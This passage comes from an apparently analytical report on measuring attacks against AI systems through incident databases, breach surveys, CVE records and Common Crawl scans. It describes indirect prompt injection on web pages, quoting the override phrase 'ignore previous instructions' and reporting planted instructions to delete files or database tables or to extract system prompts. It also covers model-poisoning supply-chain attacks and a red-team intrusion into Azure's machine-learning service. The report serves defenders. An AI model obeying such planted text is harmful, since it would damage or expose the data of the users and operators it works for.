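*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with incidents up to 2024. The search returned 254 "attacks", but the final set includes only 12 cases from the database.

Twelve is just under 1% of the 1,366 incidents in the database by March 2026. The true share could be higher, because the study ended in 2024 and a keyword search misses attacks that journalists described in other words. But if most of the 254 search results are as irrelevant as the Libyan drone, the share is far below the 19% that counting them all as attacks would give. The 2021 analysis that Brennen cites also suggests a low share. In that analysis, 95% of the 169 incidents were unintentional, which leaves about eight deliberate ones, including any in which people used AI against someone else.

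Attacks on AI systems therefore probably make up a few per cent of the general database. Most of the increase in Stanford's count probably comes from other kinds of harm, so the increase is weak evidence of whether AI systems are being attacked more often.

### Criminals and researchers in ATLAS

Every ATLAS case study is about security, but many of the attackers are researchers. MITRE's (2023) fact sheet describes a criminal attack on a foreign tax authority's facial-recognition system that caused losses of more than $77 million.

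Microsoft's own staff carried out another of the attacks, on the company's Azure machine-learning service. According to Tidjon and Khomh, the team read Microsoft's publications, used valid accounts to enter the internal network, found the model and its training data, and crafted inputs that fooled the live service. Tidjon and Khomh count this among their "real-world" attacks, although it was an internal exercise.

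Researchers and security companies also have more reason than victims to submit cases to MITRE ATLAS. Trend Micro, a security company, contributed research on how a supply-chain compromise could poison a model's development pipeline. It advertised the acceptance as a rare achievement because MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020. A company that has lost money to an attacker gains no such publicity, so ATLAS probably overrepresents demonstrations relative to crimes.

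MITRE added a "maturity" label in October 2025 that helps readers tell the difference:

- Feasible means that the technique has worked in a research setting.
- Demonstrated means that it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic AI system.
- Realized means that a real attacker has used it in an incident.

The labels apply to techniques, not case studies, and one incident is enough to label a technique "Realized". In the July 2026 data file, MITRE (2026) rates the general technique of acquiring public AI artefacts as Realized but the narrower technique of acquiring public datasets as only Demonstrated. Teams should check the label on the exact technique in their threat model. To count criminal attacks, they still have to read each case study to see who carried out the attack.

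### Figures that don't survive tracing

Krawczyk and colleagues begin their review with two sets of numbers to show the scale of attacks on AI. Both look like weaker evidence when checked against their original sources.

The review says that an earlier study documented 89 real-world attack scenarios from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. This is Tidjon and Khomh's study, and the total also includes 14 academic papers, which the review doesn't mention. The 60 database records in the total are the unfiltered results of the keyword search. The 2025 study reports a similar total, 93, but its sources are very different:

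| Source of "real-world" scenarios | 2022 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 15 | 26 |
| AI Incident Database | 60 | 12 |
| Research papers | 14 | 55 |
| Total | 89 | 93 |

Research papers supplied 16% of the scenarios in 2022 and 59% in 2025, so the change from 89 to 93 is not a trend. The mix of sources also affects the studies' finding that convolutional neural networks, a type of model common in image recognition, are among the most targeted. Academics have long used image classifiers to study adversarial examples, so a sample with many academic papers will include many attacks on these classifiers. Foundjem and colleagues also list GPT-2 as a convolutional network, although it is a language model with a different design.

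The review's other figures come from a 2025 working paper by Olutimehin and colleagues. They cover 500 attacks in a "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset", of which 53.6% targeted models, 35.2% data and 11.2% deployment. ATLAS can't have supplied 500 recorded attacks, because it had only 33 case studies in October 2025. Adding its 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques still gives only 145 entries. Until someone identifies the 500 attacks, these percentages are not a sound basis for allocating a security budget.

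### Developer discussions and CVE records

Developers often discuss a security problem in public before anyone gives it an identifier. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examined about 2.2 million posts from Hugging Face and linked GitHub projects. Only about 1% contained an explicit security term such as "vulnerability" or "CVE". A classifier trained on 723 hand-labelled posts identified 312,868 security discussions, 14% of the total, across more than 4,600 projects.

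Only 320 of the discussions, about 0.1%, had a link to a CVE identifier. It would be wrong to conclude that 99.9% of AI vulnerabilities go unrecorded, for several reasons:

- The classifier made mistakes. When the researchers checked a sample, 13.3% of the posts were not about security.
- The definition is broad. It includes accidental conditions that make a system unavailable, such as a program that crashes because it doesn't recognise a file type. Compatibility problems of this kind were the most common category, appearing in 35% of the 753 posts the researchers analysed in detail.
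- Many posts can concern one flaw, which needs only one CVE.
- Some posts refer to a CVE only through a link to another page. Tidjon and Khomh had to follow such links partly by hand, and an automatic count can miss them.

A narrower comparison still leaves a large gap. Removing 13.3% of the discussions leaves about 271,000. If 23% of those involve flaws that let an attacker run code or do similar damage, as in the detailed sample, that group contains about 61,000 discussions. Even if all 320 CVE links belonged to this group, they would cover only 0.5% of it. This estimate is rough because Hugging Face supplied almost half of the detailed sample but less than 3% of all the discussions.

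The CVE system is also better suited to a bug in a particular version of a package, which the maintainer can fix in the next version, than to a model's general tendency to follow planted instructions. That tendency doesn't come from a faulty line of code, and no version removes it. Vendors issue many of the identifiers, and some vendors' disclosure policies don't treat such behaviour as a vulnerability. An operator that tracks only CVEs will learn about flaws in the software around its model but much less about flaws in the model itself.

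Nguyen and colleagues describe the growth in discussions as exponential. On Hugging Face, the number rose from 487 in 2022 to 4,773 in 2024, but the site only introduced its discussion feature in late 2022, so the first figure covers only the feature's first months. The GitHub figures are better evidence of growth, since they more than doubled from 2022 to 2023 and reached 83,561 in 2024. The increase could still come from more developers and projects as well as more problems per project.

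### Why a count is not a rate

An incident enters a public record only if someone detects it and then discloses it:

recorded incidents = true incidents × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

The chance of disclosure here applies only to incidents that someone has already detected. If 1,000 incidents happen in a year, and organisations detect 30% of them and disclose 10% of those they detect, then they detect 300 and disclose 30. The other 970, or 97%, never appear in any database. These numbers are invented, and the table shows the results for different values.

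| Year | True incidents | Chance of detection | Chance of disclosure | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 30% | 10% | 30 |
| Better detection | 1,000 | 60% | 10% | 60 |
| Better detection and fewer incidents | 700 | 60% | 10% | 42 |
| New duty to report | 1,000 | 30% | 40% | 120 |
| More incidents and more secrecy | 2,000 | 30% | 4% | 24 |

Better detection alone doubles the count. In the third row, the count rises by 40% although the true number of incidents falls by 30%. In the last row, the count falls although incidents double. A reader who sees only the final column can't tell whether incidents rose, fell or stayed the same.

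Anthropic's search of its old evaluations added four incidents to the public record from July 2026 onwards, though the earliest had happened in January. A chart by date of disclosure would show a sudden increase in the summer because Anthropic had started looking. New reporting laws in California and New York could similarly raise future counts.

The chances of detection and disclosure also differ by type of incident, which distorts comparisons between threats. Suppose there are 100 cases of a chatbot giving offensive answers and 100 thefts of a model. Users notice 90% of the offensive answers and publicise half of those, which makes 45 records. Companies detect 20% of the thefts and disclose 5% of those, which makes one record. Thefts are half of the incidents but 2% of the records. The small share of attacks in the AI Incident Database is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare.

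An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of systems, organisations or uses in which they could have occurred. Even a perfect count of incidents would not be enough to calculate this rate, and none of these databases records how many AI systems are in use. If incidents doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 while agents in use rose from 100,000 to 400,000, the rate would fall from 1% to 0.5%.

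### What the records can support

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a threat is real, and a detailed one can show how it works. MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, the agent in the gym-booking case, by mapping attack patterns to ATLAS and looking for techniques that attackers depend on, since blocking one could stop several attacks. This kind of analysis doesn't require a complete or representative sample.

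Developer discussions can also provide early warning. Attackers exploited a flaw in the build process of Ultralytics, a widely used computer-vision package, to publish versions that secretly mined cryptocurrency. Developers noticed that the published package didn't match the project's code and reported the mismatch on GitHub. Users of other projects that depended on the package reported the mining separately. Nguyen and colleagues note that formal disclosure in a vulnerability database can take up to 392 days, so an operator should also follow the discussion pages of the packages it relies on.

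The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for incomplete coverage of fast-changing threats, including those to systems of agents, and for relying on documented attacks instead of looking ahead. MITRE had already added several agent techniques that October, and its move to monthly releases should further shorten the delay in covering new threats. Relying on documented attacks makes ATLAS more useful as evidence, and its Feasible label lets it include techniques that nobody has yet used in a crime.

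The maintainers' stated aims are mostly compatible with these limits. The AI Incident Database exists to help people avoid repeating failures, which requires good descriptions more than complete counts. MITRE is more ambitious and hopes its incident-sharing scheme will allow risk analysis "at scale". More reports would help, particularly from victims who won't speak publicly. But organisations choose whether to take part, so even with a large collection, analysts couldn't calculate an incident rate without knowing how many systems the members run and estimating how many incidents they miss.

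The operator of the support agent can use these sources to add threats to its table and to design exercises from real cases, but not to fill in the "events a year" column. Its own logs of blocked attempts and wrong refunds are a better starting point for that estimate, even if they cover only a few months.

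## What surveys and field measurements show

A survey or scan covers a known number of organisations or web pages, so, unlike an incident database, it can produce a rate. The rates published so far suggest that attacks on AI systems are a small share of the intrusions organisations detect, but this evidence has a large gap. The survey with the best sample, run for the UK government, doesn't list attacks on AI among its types of breach, and the best-known survey that covers them comes from IBM, which sells security products.

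### What an early industry survey asked

*Machine Learning Security in Industry (2022)* asked practitioners, "Did you already experience a circumvention of your AI based workflows, products or systems?" Those who answered yes gave the number of cases, with "more than four" as the highest option, and described the most severe one.

The question sets no time limit, so the answers can't give an annual rate. "Circumvention" is also vague, so one engineer might count a fraudster who fooled a detector, while another might count a colleague who bypassed an inconvenient tool. A separate question asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, their risk of an attack in the next 12 months, which measures concern rather than experience.

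Surveys from this period found low to medium concern about AI security. Grosse and colleagues' *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, the practitioner survey described earlier, suggested that this might reflect a small attack surface, because companies gave outsiders little access to their models. That explanation fits a bank's internal fraud detector better than a customer-support agent, which reads whatever customers send it.

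### The UK government's breaches survey

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office commission a yearly survey of cyber attacks. For DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the research company Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. It weighted the answers to represent all UK businesses with employees and some IT, and all registered charities.

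In the survey, 43% of businesses identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Phishing affected 38% of all businesses, impersonation 12% and malware 7%. If a planted instruction made a company's AI support agent leak records, the company might report it as unauthorised access by outsiders (1% of businesses) or as another type of breach (2%). The results therefore can't show how often AI systems are attacked.

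Surveys do show how many organisations have AI systems that could be attacked. About 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, rising to 39% of medium-sized businesses and 45% of large ones. An attack rate calculated across all businesses therefore understates the rate among adopters. If 1% of all businesses suffered an attack on an AI system, and only the 21% that had adopted AI could suffer one, the rate among adopters would be almost 5%.

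DSIT also found that 24% of businesses using, adopting or considering AI had cyber security practices for managing its risks. Another 38% planned to introduce them within a year, and 31% had no plans to. The 24% may understate preparation among businesses already using AI, because the group includes firms that hadn't yet installed any.

The survey's general findings show that only 25% of businesses had a formal incident response plan, although 76% of large businesses did. Among businesses that identified a breach or attack, 40% reported their most disruptive one outside the organisation. The share that reaches a public database must be lower, since an outside report may go only to a bank or an IT supplier.

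### IBM's breach reports

IBM's yearly *Cost of a Data Breach* report includes direct questions about AI. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. According to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated*, the Ponemon Institute conducted the research, and IBM sponsored and analysed it. IBM has a commercial interest in the results, which include an average saving of $1.93 million from extensive use of AI and automation.

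The report has separate figures for attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and "shadow AI" (AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval). The 2025 figures for the last two are derived from the increases that IBM and Cybersecurity Dive reported.

| Kind of event | What the percentage is a share of | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of an AI model or application | Organisations in the sample | 13% | More than 20% |
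| Attack that uses AI | Malicious breaches | About 16% | About 25% |
| Incident involving shadow AI | Security incidents | Less than 22% | 43% |

Each row has a different denominator, so adding the percentages together would not give a meaningful total. One event can also belong in two rows, for example if an attacker uses AI to break into a company's chatbot.

#### Attacks on AI systems

The figure of more than 20% describes only organisations that had already had a breach, so it would be misleading to write that "one in five companies" had suffered an attack on its AI. If, hypothetically, 5% of all organisations had such a breach in a year, a fifth of them would be 1% of all organisations.

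The increase from 13% looks too large to be chance, since a gap of seven percentage points would be unusual in two random samples of about 600. But more frequent attacks are only one possible explanation. More organisations may have had AI systems to attack. The wording also differs between the reports. IBM (2025) refers to breaches "of" AI models or applications, while IBM (2026) refers to breaches "targeting" them, which could include failed attempts on the AI itself.

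Better detection could also account for much of the increase. In 2025, another 8% of organisations said they didn't know whether they had been compromised in this way. If all of them had been, the true figure would already have been 21%.

IBM called the number of AI-related breaches in 2025 small, but concluded that AI was "an easy, high value target". Its main evidence was that 97% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked AI access controls. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* puts that year's sample at 600, so the 97% is a share of about 78 organisations. Judging whether missing controls made a breach more likely would also require the percentage for organisations whose AI was not breached, because if that were 95%, missing controls would explain very little.

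In the 2025 report, 60% of AI-related incidents led to compromised data and 31% to operational disruption.

#### Attacks that use AI

IBM found that deepfake impersonation and AI-enabled malware made up most of the AI-enabled breaches in 2026. Victims can't easily tell whether an attacker used AI, especially to write an email or a program. In DSIT's 44 in-depth interviews, most organisations were not explicitly aware of AI in attempted attacks but assumed that attackers were using it. If IBM's respondents reasoned the same way, some of the 56% rise in IBM's figure could reflect a change in what people assume.

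It also matters which kind of attack a cost refers to. IBM's press release gives an average cost of $6 million for AI-enabled breaches, while IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives the same figure for model inversion, an attack on an AI system. The match may be a coincidence, but an organisation that confused the two when budgeting would pay for the wrong defences.

#### Staff use of unapproved AI

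Cybersecurity Dive reports that the share of security incidents involving shadow AI more than doubled to 43% in IBM's 2026 report. Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, reports in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that employees' use of unapproved AI tripled to 45%.

IBM's number is about incidents and Verizon's is about use, so they do not confirm each other. An employee who pastes a customer list into an unapproved chatbot has exposed data without any attacker. The remedies are approved tools and limits on what staff can upload, but these would not protect a company's own agent from a planted instruction.

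### Injected instructions on the public web

Researchers can look for indirect prompt injection without waiting for victims to report it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in the October 2025 archive of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses.

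Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections. They appeared on 9,676 pages at 285 hosts (web servers with different names). That is about eight pages per million and one host in 87,000.

The study's headline totals of 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages at 2,042 hosts are higher because they include results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The researchers searched these specifically for the suspicious phrases, so the results include no count of harmless pages. Dividing all 2,042 hosts by the number in the Common Crawl sample would therefore overstate prevalence about sevenfold.

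The larger collection is still useful for finding out what people who plant instructions want:

| Apparent aim | Injections | Share of 15,387 | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
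| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Extract a system prompt or secrets | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an injection can have several aims. The most common wording was an instruction for the reader's AI system to return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but a site owner who disrupts a program copying the site may see it as self-defence. In the Common Crawl sample, about 81% of the injections came from site operators and less than 2% from users' comments and posts.

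The more dangerous instructions were rare. Besides the 13 attempts to extract information, the researchers found 157 attempts to make an AI system run commands, for example to delete a database table. About 87% of all injections were invisible to a person viewing the page.

#### Whether the instructions did any harm

The study asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). They had no tools, so a successful injection could only spoil a summary. The study doesn't identify any victims.

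Based on these figures, an agent that reads 1,000 random pages a day would encounter roughly three pages with an injection each year. At a 1.6% success rate, it would follow an injected instruction about once every 20 years. That instruction would probably ask for random numbers rather than customer records.

Real agents don't read random pages, though. An agent that screens job applicants or compares products reads pages whose authors have a reason to influence it. The estimate also doesn't apply to the support agent's tickets, because an attacker can write as many as they like and send them straight to the agent.

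The count is also a lower bound. A search for known English phrases misses other languages, reworded instructions and text inside images. Common Crawl has little content from behind logins, and a malicious site can hide an injection from everyone except the AI agents it targets. Khodayari and colleagues cite a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks that describes disguised injections of this kind.

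#### Whether injections are becoming more common

Khodayari and colleagues call the injections highly durable because, among affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection in that copy. The sample leaves out injections that site owners had removed before October 2025, so this figure reflects the age of the surviving injections and doesn't measure how long a typical one lasts. When the team rechecked injections in the visible parts of web pages in January 2026, about a third were gone.

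Google scanned several monthly editions of Common Crawl for indirect prompt injections. SecurityWeek explains that Google searched for known patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false matches. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Khodayari and colleagues note that Google did not estimate how common the injections were, so the increase could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

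Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google on sites that told AI assistants to delete all the files on a user's machine. Google thought the instruction was unlikely to work and mostly found individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. In a separate study, researchers at the security company Forcepoint saw the same wording on several domains and took it as a sign of organised tools. Neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

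In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, 54 templates accounted for 95% of injections. This reuse is weak evidence that the injections were coordinated, because website owners often copy technical tricks from one another.

### Decoys, exposed servers and model files

Security researchers also use honeypots, which are decoy systems that record what attackers try. A honeypot that imitates an unprotected AI server measures attempts, not victims, because it contains nothing real to steal. One automated scanner can also make most of the recorded attempts. Suppose 100 decoys record 6,000 attempts in 30 days, an average of two per decoy per day. If a single program made 5,400 of them, all other sources combined averaged only one attempt per decoy every five days.

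Scans for exposed AI servers and agent tools count the systems that strangers can reach, whether or not anyone has attacked them. They can't show what share of all AI servers is exposed, because they can't detect the ones behind a firewall. An operator can learn more by scanning its own addresses, since it knows how many servers it has and which should be private.

Some website owners now set honeypots for AI agents by planting text that tells an agent to contact an outside address or do something else that reveals it is a machine. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 of these injections, on 41 pages at 18 hosts. An operator who finds such a contact in its agent's logs learns, with little harm done, that the agent follows planted text.

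The malspark scan described earlier works out to about 1.5 malicious models per million Hugging Face repositories. Its download counts don't show whether the files harmed anyone. An operator's risk depends on which models it chooses, so a company that only uses well-known models from their original publishers faces a different risk from one that tries dozens of unfamiliar copies.

### How AI-specific attacks compare with ordinary intrusions

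General breach reports show how attackers usually get in:

| Source | What it counts | Period | Main ways in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | More than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries | November 2024 to October 2025 | Software vulnerabilities 31%, stolen or misused credentials 13% |
| ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency | Intrusions among 4,875 incidents in the EU | July 2024 to June 2025 | Phishing 60%, vulnerabilities 21.3%, botnets 10%, malicious applications 8% |
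| CERT-EU, which protects EU institutions | Nine significant incidents | 2025 | Vulnerabilities in seven of the nine |

The Verizon figures come from the company's press release, Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026), Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) and Underhill's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA* gives ENISA's incident count and smaller categories. CERT-EU reports its own cases.

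ENISA's four routes account for 99.3% of intrusions, which leaves less than 1% for everything else, or about 2% at most after allowing for rounding. Any AI-specific route that the agency recorded separately must fall within that remainder. But the larger categories could also include some attacks on AI. An analyst could reasonably record EchoLeak as a software vulnerability, and an email with a planted instruction as phishing.

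A similar calculation isn't possible with Verizon's headline figures, because the two main routes account for only 44% of breaches. Verizon also reports that 48% of breaches involved a third party such as a supplier, up 60% on the year before. The LiteLLM compromise would count as a third-party breach. The attackers targeted AI software but used stolen publishing credentials and ordinary malware.

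Both reports cover a period before the agent incidents of 2026, so they are good evidence that conventional weaknesses dominated until late 2025, but they can't show whether AI-specific attacks have grown since. They still give operators a reason to patch software and protect credentials first, because attackers can use conventional weaknesses to reach an AI system.

#### Why the general reports disagree

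ENISA ranks phishing first, while Verizon ranks software vulnerabilities first. The periods they cover overlap by eight months, so timing is unlikely to explain the whole difference, and definition and sample matter more. ENISA's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups* counts fraudulent phone calls and malicious advertising as phishing. Its percentages cover intrusions, whereas Verizon's cover confirmed breaches worldwide, and many phishing attempts never become a breach.

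ENISA's percentages also don't apply to all 4,875 incidents, because almost 80% of those were denial-of-service attacks by political activists. These attacks flood a website with traffic and don't require breaking into it. Multiplying 4,875 by 60% to count phishing intrusions would therefore give a number several times too high.

The cost figures differ even more. The average breach in IBM's study cost $4.99 million. In DSIT's survey, the median cost of a business's most disruptive breach or attack was £0, and 95% of businesses put it at £4,000 or less. DSIT counts phishing emails that fooled nobody, and most of the businesses its sample represents are very small. IBM studies only organisations that had a data breach, and it reports a mean, which a few huge losses can raise. IBM's average would therefore greatly overstate most of the risks in a small company's threat table, and DSIT's median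 would value a large company's risks at £0.

### What a clean record proves

Most operators will have no known attack on their AI systems. The rule of three shows how much reassurance that gives. Suppose each deployment has a probability p of an incident in a year. The chance that n independent deployments all avoid one is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

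(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If 300 deployments run for a year without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a supplier with 20,000 customers would have 200 incidents a year. A single incident among the 300 would raise that upper limit to about 1.6%.

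The time covered matters as much as the number of deployments. If the 300 deployments had each run for only a month, they would total 25 years of use, and the limit would be about 12% a year.

Undetected attacks weaken the result further. If operators detect only a share d of incidents, a clean record limits the rate of detected incidents to 3/n, so the limit on all incidents is 3/(n × d):

| Deployments with no known incident in a year | All incidents detected | 30% detected | 10% detected |
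|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 33% | No useful limit |
| 300 | 1% | 3.3% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.33% | 1% |

Nobody has a reliable value for the detection rate, d. After a prompt injection, the logs can contain only permitted actions, so 10% is a plausible assumption for an operator that doesn't record what its agent reads. An operator can improve detection on its own, and going from 10% to 30% tightens the limit as much as tripling the number of deployments.

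The rule also assumes that deployments are independent, but those from the same supplier are not, because they can share flaws. Copilot's customers could have reported clean records until researchers found EchoLeak, although the same email might have worked against many of them. If all 300 deployments share a flaw, their combined record may provide little more evidence about it than one deployment's record.

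If a survey has no question about attacks on AI, d is zero and the formula gives no limit. DSIT could fix this by adding one question asking businesses that have adopted AI whether, in the last 12 months, anyone outside the organisation had made an AI system disclose information or take an action it should not have. The 2025/2026 sample would have included roughly 440 such businesses if adoption in the unweighted sample matched the national estimate. If none of them reported a case, the limit on detected attacks would be about 0.7% a year.
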